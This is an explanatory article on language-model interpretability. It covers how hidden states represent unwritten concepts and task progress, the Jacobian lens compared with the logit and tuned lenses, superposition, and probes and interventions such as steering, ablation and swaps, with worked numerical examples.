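# How language models internally track task progress and recognise concepts that are never written

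## Hidden states, features and concepts that are never written

A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called hidden states, which can represent a concept whose name never appears in the text. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a protein as a string of amino-acid letters, its hidden states indicate the protein's biological function. When a user asks it to count to five, its hidden states indicate "halfway" and "done" as the count proceeds, though neither word is in the request or the reply.

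Anthropic researchers reported both cases in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They used the Jacobian lens (J-lens), a method that lists the words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say. Other work from the same summer found that smaller open models track how much of an answer remains and whether an attempt is succeeding. Judging these findings requires knowing how a model computes its hidden states, what it means for a state to carry a concept, and how researchers test whether the concept affects the model's behaviour.

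### How a transformer computes a hidden state

Claude and most other current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for Claude, the last two tokens of "crookedly" are "ook" and "edly". The transformer takes a sequence of tokens and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats, so the model's output becomes part of its input.

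Each token occupies a position, and at each position the model keeps one vector, an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the residual stream, or hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a shared channel between layers. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that token. Each layer then computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so that after layer $\ell$ the state is a plain sum:

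$$h_\ell = \text{embedding} + \text{output of layer } 1 + \dots + \text{output of layer } \ell$$

Information that one layer adds to the hidden-state vector stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 layers.

A layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention takes information from the vectors at some positions and adds it to the vector at another. In these models, attention can't use later positions, so the hidden state at "three" in a count to five depends only on the request and the numbers so far. If that state represents "halfway", the model has computed that from this information.

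After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get the scores for the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which would apply the unembedding directly to the embedding. The best it could learn is which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Predictions that use more of the context than the current token require layers.

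The content of the state changes with depth. The Anthropic paper places layers on a scale from 0 (the first) to 100 (the last). J-lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Abstract concepts appear between about 38 and 92, and in the last few layers the readings mostly show the predicted next token.

### Features as directions

The usual working assumption is that each property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. A hidden state is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present. A direction that represents one property or concept is called a feature. There is less agreement about which properties count as features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They lean towards defining features as properties to which a large enough network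 would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate the measurement of a feature with two concepts, "cat" and "happy", in two dimensions. To put numbers on it, let the cat direction be (1, 0) and the happy direction (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 has the hidden state

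$$2\,(1,\,0) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.6,\,0.8)$$

The obvious measure of cat, the inner product of the state with the cat direction, is too high. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives 2.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.6. The two directions are not at right angles, so happy adds 0.6 to the reading for cat, which is called interference. The vector (1, −0.75) is at right angles to happy, so happy adds nothing to its inner product with the state, which is 2.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 2, the correct strength. The direction that best reads out a feature can therefore differ from the direction that puts it into the state.

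Describing features as straight directions is also an approximation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve that bends through several dimensions. This exception is particularly relevant to progress tracking because the character count is a running count.

### More features than dimensions

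A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

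Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour and −0.81 on each of the other two. A non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the −0.81 readings. The 0.31 readings do little harm as long as neighbouring features are rarely active together.

The number of *nearly* perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a model needs if it has *m* features and any given text activates at most *k* of them. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/*k*, the active features together cannot distort any reading by more than ε. Sets of directions that meet this condition exist once the number of dimensions is of the order of $k^2 \log m$, and the same paper proves that linear readings cannot work with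 far fewer. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but doubling the number active at once takes about four times the dimensions.

*Representational Capacity* (2026) cites evidence from a working model, Claude 3 Sonnet, from which researchers extracted millions of features in 2024. Each feature is a direction in the model's hidden state, and there are orders of magnitude more features than dimensions. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a faint signal for a concept may be only interference from other concepts. It is harder to say how many of the extracted features are separate in the model, because the count also depends on the extraction method.

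### What counts as an unwritten concept

An unwritten concept is one that a hidden state represents although its name appears neither in the model's context nor in anything the model later writes. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so "spider" qualifies. Translation produces borderline cases. If the hidden state holds the English word "big" and the model writes the Chinese word for it, the model has expressed the concept in writing without using its English name.

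A concept found in a model's hidden states may only echo the input. The state at the first layer encodes little more than the current token, and attention can carry a word from one position to later ones, so we should expect to find words that the prompt contains. Closely related words can also appear, and these technically count as unwritten. After Sonnet 4.5 has read the single word "shark" in a list, the J-lens readout already includes "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Such words are much weaker evidence of recognition than finding a protein's function when the prompt contains only a string of letters.

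Next-token predictions can also be mistaken for unwritten concepts, because the model's whole computation serves to produce them. The Anthropic researchers separated the two by asking the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in the readout across a range of layers, and only the final layers switched to "edly", the next token. Checking only the next token is not enough to show that a concept is never written, because the model may write it later. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, for example, its hidden state can hold the planned rhyme word at the start of the line, and the word appears in the output by the end of the line.

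Finally, the name may come only from the researcher. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read one chosen property from hidden states, and it is named after that property even if it has picked up on something else. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained probes, with some success, to tell which tenth of a reasoning text a hidden state came from. But the labels were position divided by total length, and the paper warns that the probes may partly be reading token position and expected length. The J-lens is less prone to this problem because it produces its words through the model's own unembedding. A person still chooses which entries in the list to take seriously, though. "Halfway" and "done" were among the words the researchers had pinned for display.

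### Progress representations

A progress representation is a feature that encodes how much of a task is done, which step it is at, or how well it is going. Some, such as "halfway", have a one-word name and are also unwritten concepts. Others are quantities with no obvious word for them.

The most local kind of progress tracking marks which intermediate result the model has reached. Claude Opus 4.5 answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. At the last position of the prompt, before the model has written any of its answer, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers.

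In longer tasks, the relevant quantity is how much is done or left. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict the number of tokens remaining in an answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the probe was off by an average of 36.6 tokens on school mathematics problems, compared with 70.2 for the best constant guess. A single estimate made at the end of the prompt and reduced by one at each token was off by 44.0, so the states in the middle of an answer add information about the remaining length that the prompt alone does not give. Probes trained on shuffled lengths did hardly better than the constant guess. Attention covers only the text so far, so any such reading is an estimate of text that does not yet exist.

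A model can be nearly finished with a wrong proof, so tracking progress is different from tracking whether the work is going well. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) searched the open model Qwen3-8B for an estimate of how likely the current approach is to succeed. They used conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs and receives +1 or −1 after each try. They found a direction by subtracting the average hidden state just before the text satisfied the rule from the average just after. On average, hidden states lie further along this direction when the model processes correct code than when it processes corrupted code.

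### Finding information and showing that the model uses it

All of these readings are correlations, meaning that the hidden state varies with the property. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares a merely correlated state to a scoreboard, which follows the game without influencing it. To find out whether a state influences what the model does, researchers have to intervene by editing the state and letting the remaining layers run.

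Steering adds a feature's direction to the state, and ablation removes it. A swap exchanges the strengths of two features. In the two-dimensional example, swapping cat and happy turns (2.6, 0.8) into 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6). In a real hidden state, a swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two directions unchanged. When the Anthropic researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs, Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6", so later layers had evidently been using the edited feature.

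In other cases, removing a quantity that can be decoded from the hidden state does not lower accuracy. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. In the harder versions of the task, a probe could recover the nesting depth from the hidden state with a correlation of 0.67, but ablating the depth direction did not lower accuracy. Blocking the attention link from each closing bracket to its opening partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. Further edits to the quantities from which the model computes attention suggested that depth still helps to set up the link between partners.

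The effect of an edit also depends on where it is made. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found a running count that a linear readout could recover at every depth tested. Changing the count at the final token left the answer unchanged at almost every site. Shifting it at all the counted items did change the answer, but only for counts up to a certain length. A null result from one edit therefore indicates only that the model does not use the feature where the edit was made.

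Even when a probe direction affects behaviour, the effect may come from only a small part of that direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for the open model Gemma-2-9B into finer features. Removing features that aligned with the probe and strongly influenced the model's output flipped the model's true-or-false answer on 13 to 27% of statements. Removing features that aligned with the probe but lacked that influence flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

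A feature can also matter for one task but not another. When Claude reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in the J-lens readout about equally often whether the model has to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changes the first two answers, but the continuation stays in fluent Spanish.

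## The Jacobian lens: reading a hidden state as a list of words

"Spider", "halfway" and "Spanish" were all J-lens readings, which are entries in a ranked list of words that the J-lens produces from a vector of numbers. The method is based on which words the model would become more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text, if the hidden state changed slightly.

### From a nudge to a fixed matrix

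The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, is an earlier, simple way to read the state at a middle layer. It treats that state as the final one and multiplies it by the unembedding to get logits, the raw token scores. This works well near the output but often returns gibberish in earlier layers. The reason may be that the direction representing "protein" at a middle layer differs from the direction that makes the model write "protein" at the end. Some later layer would then read the first direction and add the second.

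The J-lens measures how directions at a middle layer relate to directions at the end. Take the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and add a small vector $\delta$ to it. The remaining layers then run on the altered state. Because attention carries information forward, the final state can change at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough nudge, the change is proportional to the nudge:

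$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta \qquad (t' \ge t)$$

The fraction is the Jacobian, a square table of slopes written $G_\ell(t, t')$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final state changes as the $j$-th number of the earlier state rises. Multiplying the change in the final state by the unembedding gives the nudge's effect on every token's score.

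These slopes differ from prompt to prompt and from position to position. The J-lens takes their average over source positions, over all positions from the source onwards, and over a large set of prompts:

$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t' \ge t}{\text{mean}}\ G_\ell(t, t')$$

There is one such matrix for each layer, and it stays the same for every text that researchers later examine. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by the matrix and then apply the model's own last steps:

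$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies to its final state. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. In effect, a single matrix replaces all the layers after $\ell$.

Neither the softmax nor the division in the normalisation step changes the order of the tokens. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out, a token's rank therefore depends only on the inner product between the hidden state and one fixed direction for that token, called its J-lens vector. Apart from a fixed rescaling of coordinates in the normalisation step, the J-lens vectors are the rows of $W_U J_\ell$.

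The readout can contain only single tokens from the vocabulary. Claude has no single token for "blackmail", so the J-lens shows "black" and a person has to complete the word. Extensions of the method cover longer phrases. At some positions and layers, the Anthropic researchers couldn't interpret the top tokens. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content that they failed to recognise.

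### A worked example

Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, the vocabulary has three tokens, and there is no normalisation. The state at a middle layer is $h = (1, 0)$. The later layers, on average, exchange the two coordinates:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (0, 1)$$

The tokens are "K" (the letter for the amino acid lysine), "protein" and "the". The logit lens takes the inner product of each token's unembedding row with $h$, and the J-lens takes it with $Jh$.

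| Token | Unembedding row | Logit lens score | Logit lens softmax | J-lens score | J-lens softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.212 |
| protein | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.245 | 1 | 0.576 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.212 |

For the logit lens, the three exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086, and "K" comes first. For the J-lens, they are 1, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 4.718, and "protein" comes first. The results differ because the logit lens is applied as if the first coordinate already had its final meaning at this layer.

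The figure of 0.576 describes what states like this one tend to make the model write across many contexts. It is not the probability that the model will write "protein" in this context, where it may never do so.

### Why the slopes need averaging

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to name a concept with how the model is using that concept in the prompt. Suppose nudging the state towards "spider" raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of ten prompts. In only one of them, a question about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 3. A lens built from that prompt alone would label the direction "eight". Averaged over all ten prompts, the effect on "spider" is still 1, while the effect on "eight" falls to 0.3.

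Of all small nudges of a fixed size, one along a token's J-lens vector raises that token's score the most on average over the contexts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives this from the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Averaging loses accuracy on any one prompt, because an average slope cannot reproduce what the later layers will do with a particular text.

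### Fitting the lens

The Anthropic researchers used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data. They computed the slopes by backpropagation, a procedure used to train networks that traces an output back to everything that influenced it. *Anthropic's J-lens a research engineer's analysis* explains that one backward pass yields one row of the matrix for all layers at once, so each sequence needs as many passes as the hidden state has entries. With 4,000 entries, 1,000 sequences take 4 million passes.

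On Claude Sonnet 4.5, a lens fitted on only 10 sequences outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more data improved it modestly. Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports fitting a lens for an open model with 397 billion parameters on four prompts, which took about an hour on eight H200 processors. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, offers ready-made lenses for 36 open models.

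The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 measures effects on the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. Using medians instead of means gave similar results. So did holding fixed which positions the model attends to, though this sometimes produced directions with stronger causal effects.

The benefit of looking at later positions is less clear. Nanda reads the Anthropic comparisons as showing that later positions account for most of the improvement over the logit lens, because a lens restricted to the current position only mildly outperforms it. In one of the review's examples, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" among other facts at "Jordan". That word is unlikely to come next, but slopes that reach later positions can pick it up.

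Results on a smaller model suggest a smaller contribution. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) fitted lenses for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and counted the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 per prompt over six kinds of task. A lens built only from effects on the same position averaged 17.1, and a lens without those effects averaged 15.0. Each partial lens comes fairly close to the full one, so the two seem to carry much of the same information. However, this count increases with the number of places a concept appears, whereas Anthropic's test measures only whether it appears anywhere.

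Yan and colleagues also found that a minority of position pairs account for most of the total size of the slopes. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count to 22.1. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens compared

The logit lens is the J-lens with $J_\ell$ set to the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged. Like the J-lens, the tuned lens uses a separate map for each layer, but researchers train that map to reproduce the model's next-token distribution. The map multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a bias, a vector that is the same for every input.

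The Anthropic researchers compared the three methods on six sets of prompts, called multihop, association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt requires an intermediate concept that neither appears in the text nor is the predicted output, such as "spider" in the question about legs. The concept always has a one-token name. For each prompt, the researchers chose one position in advance and checked whether the concept was among the top *k* tokens there at any layer. They combined the results for different values of *k* into a score that is 1 if the lens always ranks the concept first.

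The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multihop and association, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, which gives no hint of the concept.

A lens gets full credit in this test if the concept appears at a late layer, where the logit lens also works. Nanda suspects that the scores therefore miss some of the J-lens's practical advantage, which lies in earlier layers. On a prompt that the model answers with "red" after working out that the planet is Mars, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 on.

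*J-Space* (2026) extends the comparison to an open model, Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

A lens can produce the right word even if its direction for that word isn't the one the model computes with, so the Anthropic researchers also compared the lenses by intervening on the model. They removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. On the multihop prompts, removing the J-lens direction moved it about twice as far as removing either of the other lenses' directions. They then replaced one intermediate concept with another and checked whether the model's top answer changed to the one that follows from the replacement. This worked substantially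 more often with J-lens directions in all three sizes of Claude they tested.

The removal test somewhat favours the J-lens, because the lens's directions come from measurements of what changes the output. The replacement test is stricter, because inserting "ant" has to make the model produce "6". A direction that only made the model say "ant" would fail.

### Why the best predictor hides the steps

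When the researchers scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the order reversed. The tuned lens predicted best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found the same weakness in a small model from 2019, where the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token at all 11 layers.

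The tuned lens's training objective explains the reversal. Its map for layer 38 is trained to output "red" whenever the model will eventually say "red". Suppose the state at that layer already indicates that the answer will be a colour, and "red" is the most likely colour. Training then rewards the map for outputting "red", even if the model has not yet identified Mars. Any clue that correlates with the answer helps, whether or not the model itself uses it. Training would penalise the map for outputting "Mars" at this layer, because the model's final answer is "red".

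In the earliest layers, the tuned lens hardly uses the hidden state. The Anthropic researchers found that its matrix there is close to the identity, and that nearly all of its difference from the logit lens comes from the bias, which is the same for every text. The tuned lens can therefore predict better than the logit lens at these layers without extracting any information about the particular text.

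The Jacobian is instead used to answer a question that Nanda puts roughly like this: if the model thought about a concept very slightly more, on an arbitrary prompt, what would it become more likely to say? A change that small leaves the later layers doing what they were already doing. It doesn't set off the inferences that a strong presence of the concept would, so the words that become more likely stay close to the concept itself.

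A Jacobian and a regression would give the same matrix if hidden states had a Gaussian, or bell-curve, distribution. This follows from a 1981 theorem by the statistician Charles Stein, which Yan and colleagues apply to a function that sends a hidden state to the average of the final states that follow it. Under that condition, the average slope of this function, which the Jacobian gives, would equal the slope of the best linear fit, which the regression gives.

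For the function $f(h) = h^3$ of a single number, this holds if $h$ follows the standard bell curve. The average of the slope $3h^2$ is then 3, and so is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. It fails if $h$ is only ever 1 or −1. The slope of $f$ is still 3 at both points, but $f(h)$ equals $h$ there, so the best-fitting line has slope 1. The two slopes differ because the derivative describes what a small change in $h$ would do, whereas regression describes how the output varies across the cases that occur.

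The theorem gives no reason to expect the tuned lens and the J-lens to agree in practice. Hidden states are not Gaussian, and the final state depends on more than one of them, as the Anthropic researchers point out about a related lens they built for longer words. If two positions tend to carry related information, regression can attribute one's contribution to the other, whereas the Jacobian holds the rest of the text fixed. The tuned lens also targets only the next token, while the J-lens targets all later positions.

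### The J-space

Several words in a ranked list can reflect the same concept. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) explains that J-lens vectors for different tokens can overlap, so one hidden state may give several tokens high scores. For example, "spider" and "spiders" may both rank highly because they share a direction.

For an inventory, researchers use a sparse decomposition, which approximates the hidden state as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with no negative weights:

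$$h \approx a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

A search procedure called gradient pursuit chooses the vectors greedily. Once it has included "spider", it adds "spiders" only if that accounts for part of the hidden state that the vectors already chosen do not. The J-space is the set of vectors that such sums can produce exactly, with *k* usually at most 25.

The limit on *k* is essential because the vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions. With unlimited terms and weights of either sign, the J-lens vectors could typically reproduce any state, and in many different ways. The limit makes the J-space a union of many narrow cones, one for each choice of *k* tokens, so it is not a vector space.

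In the worked example, the J-lens vectors are (0, 1) for "K", (1, 0) for "protein" and (0, −1) for "the". The J-space contains all sums of at most two of these vectors with non-negative weights, which here means every point whose first coordinate is zero or more. For the state (−1, 0.5), the nearest point in the J-space is (0, 0.5). This is the state's J-space component, and the remainder is (−1, 0). The component's squared length is 0.25, which is 20% of the state's squared length of 1.25.

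The Anthropic researchers measured how many J-lens vectors a real hidden state contains by adding vectors one at a time to an approximation of the state. They stopped when the next vector improved the approximation by less than a vector from a control set of random directions would. The number of vectors added, called the occupancy, was near zero in the first third of Claude's layers and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle layers. At that occupancy, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance in the hidden states than the same number of random directions.

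*J-Space* cautions that this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information. Most of the variation in hidden states lies outside the J-space, much of it in features for syntax and bookkeeping.

An occupancy of 25 can also represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because dozens of vectors can stand for one idea, such as "animals". The Anthropic researchers had Claude read lists of 80 words and counted how many of them were in the top 25 of the readout at each comma. When the words were unrelated, about six of those read so far appeared somewhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words that Claude had not yet read.

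The J-space component of a vector can have a large influence even when it holds a small share of the variance. The researchers built vectors for concepts from the hidden states that Claude forms when asked about them. The J-space component held a median of 6 to 7% of a vector's variance. They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category and name it, and swapped the item's vector for another item's. Swapping only the J-space components brought the new item into Claude's top five candidates in 59% of trials. Swapping only the rest of the vectors, rescaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

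### Three bands of layers

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens shows abstract concepts between roughly layers 38 and 92. The Anthropic researchers drew these boundaries from several measurements. In the first, they computed how similar every token's J-lens vector is to every other token's at each layer, then checked how closely these patterns of similarity agree between layers. The layers fell into an early block covering about a third of the network, a long middle block and a short late one, which the researchers call the sensory, workspace and motor layers.

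Four other statistics change at roughly the same depths.

| Measurement | Before layer 38 | Layers 38 to 92 | After layer 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often a top J-lens word is the model's next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| How sharply the scores peak on a few words | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often the same top word persists across nearby positions | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |
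| Share of the state's dimensions that the J-lens vectors fill | Small | Large | Larger still |

The boundaries look sharp partly because the researchers examined only 25 evenly spaced layers. Some models change more gradually, and in Qwen 3.6 27B Nanda found four or five overlapping blocks. The upper boundary is also a matter of judgement, because next-token predictions sometimes appear in the middle layers, and the Anthropic researchers admit that they have no principled definition separating these predictions from the other content there.

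All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the early layers may already represent nameable concepts that the lens fails to read. Yan and colleagues give a reason to expect the lens to fail there. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating the later layers as linear and from hidden states not being Gaussian both grow with distance from the output.

The Anthropic researchers looked for the lower boundary without using the lens. They completed sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the embeddings of two countries, in varying proportions. At each layer, they measured where the state lay on the line between the states for the two unmixed countries. In the early layers, the state moved smoothly along this line as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed near one end until the proportions reached a threshold, then switched sharply to the other.

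The boundary therefore reflects a real change in the model near that depth, not an artifact of the lens. But the switch sharpened gradually, over roughly layers 21 to 42, and when the country was unmixed, its name began to appear in the J-lens after just a few layers. The experiment shows when the model settles on one reading of an ambiguous word, but it can't rule out that earlier layers hold other concepts in a form that the J-lens misses.

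### Steering, ablation and swaps

J-lens vectors also serve to edit a hidden state. Suppose that the vector for "spider" is $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "ant" is $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and a state contains "spider" at strength 3 and "ant" at strength 1, plus unrelated content in the third coordinate:

$$h = 3v_s + 1v_t + (0, 0, 5) = (3.6,\ 0.8,\ 5)$$

Steering adds a multiple of a vector to the state:

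$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_t$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the strength of "ant" rises from 1 to 3 and "spider" stays at 3. The Anthropic researchers used steering to check that a J-lens vector represents something the model could say, rather than making the model say it immediately. They told Claude that they might implant a thought, added the vector for "lightning" while it processed the user's message, and asked what it detected. Claude named lightning only at the point in its reply where it answered the question. It reported the added concept in most trials.

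Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along a vector:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{v_s \cdot h}{v_s \cdot v_s}\,v_s$$

Ablating "spider" here subtracts (3.6, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8, 5). This reduces the score for "spider" to zero, but it also lowers the score for "ant" from 2.8 to 0.64, because the two vectors overlap. Some of the effect of an ablation may therefore come from weakening related concepts.

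A swap first works out the two strengths and then exchanges them. Let $V$ be the matrix with $v_s$ and $v_t$ as its columns, and let $V^\dagger$ be its pseudoinverse, which recovers the strengths from the state after correcting for the overlap:

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. In the example, the state's plain inner products with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, but the pseudoinverse gives the true strengths, (3, 1). Swapping these to (1, 3) changes the state by $-2v_s + 2v_t = (-0.8,\ 1.6,\ 0)$, so it becomes (2.8, 2.4, 5), with the third coordinate unchanged.

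In a real model, researchers usually make the swap at every token position and across a range of layers. Nanda expects inaccuracies in the J-lens vectors to matter more for such edits than for readings. An ablation may remove only part of a concept, and strengthening the edit to compensate also amplifies any error in the vector. Neuronpedia's developers found that swaps in smaller models easily overshoot and that restricting them to fewer layers helps.

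## Probes, sparse autoencoders and other ways to find a feature

The J-lens can list only concepts with one-token names, and most of the variation in a hidden state lies outside the J-space. Other methods don't start from the vocabulary. Researchers can train a probe for a property chosen in advance, train a sparse autoencoder to learn a large dictionary of features from unlabelled text, or have a second language model describe the hidden state in prose. The way each method works can lead it to identify a concept that the model does not represent.

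### Linear probes and differences of means

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts that have a property and texts that lack it, runs them through the model and keeps the hidden states from one layer. A linear probe turns each state $h$ into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the texts with the property and close to 0 for the rest. A simpler recipe needs no training. It subtracts the average state of one group from that of the other, $d = \mu_+ - \mu_-$, and takes $d$ as the feature's direction. A new state counts as having the property if it lies further along $d$ than the midpoint between the two averages, so that its score is positive:

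$$d \cdot \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)\right) > 0$$

Both recipes pick up anything that differs between the groups. For example, the earlier directions for "cat" and "happy" were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that every cat text contains cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1, and the other texts contain neither. The averages are (2.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), so $d$ is (2.6, 0.8). A text with happy at strength 2 and no cat has the state (1.2, 1.6), which scores 2.6 × (1.2 − 1.3) + 0.8 × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.7. The score is positive, so the probe wrongly classifies the text as containing cat. If the other texts had also contained happy at strength 1, $d$ would have been (2, 0), and the same state would have scored 2 × (1.2 − 1.6) = −0.8, which is correctly negative.

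Overlapping directions still interfere with each other when the groups are matched. With happy at strength 3, the state is (1.8, 2.4), and the matched version gives a false positive of 0.4. A trained probe can learn to cancel happy if happy's strength varies within both groups. With $w$ = (2, −1.5) and $b$ = −2, the probe gives this state a probability of 0.12 and the original cat texts 0.88.

*What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences from Project Gutenberg books as templates for closely matched passages. A language model wrote two passages in the style of each template, one showing a concept and one not. For example, "I aim to reach a million followers this year" shows ambition, while "I need the followers to see this" doesn't. The dataset has 8,000 to 15,000 passages for each of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. In Llama-3-8B, a probe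 on the state at the last token recognised ambition with 91% accuracy at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32, the last layer.

A probe may score well because of what it learned from thousands of examples rather than what the model represents, so researchers add control tasks. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the model's states so that the probe had 80 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096. Accuracy fell to 80% at layer 15 and 88% at layer 32, so most of the accuracy did not depend on a large probe. They also trained probes on randomised labels, and accuracy on the true labels fell to about 50%. This second control is weak evidence, because a probe trained on random labels cannot learn the true ones.

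Comparing with the embedding layer is more informative, because the model has not computed anything there. A probe on the last token's embedding was close to chance, as expected, but a probe on the average of all the token embeddings in a passage reached 87% accuracy. A probe can therefore get most of its accuracy on these short passages from the choice of words alone.

The same probes gave different results on longer texts. The researchers had a language model write 50 stories for each concept, each with three ten-sentence paragraphs joined by two transition sentences, and only the transitions contained the concept. They applied the probe after every word. At layer 13, the average output for ambition rose above 0.5 during the transitions and fell below it afterwards. A running average of all the states so far did not show this pattern, because most words in a story have nothing to do with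 ambition.

The state at the current word thus reflects what the text is about now, unlike an unordered count of all the words so far. But the experiment can't fully separate the concept from its vocabulary, since a sentence about ambition tends to contain words related to ambition. It also tracks the concept in text the model is reading, and does not test whether the model uses the concept.

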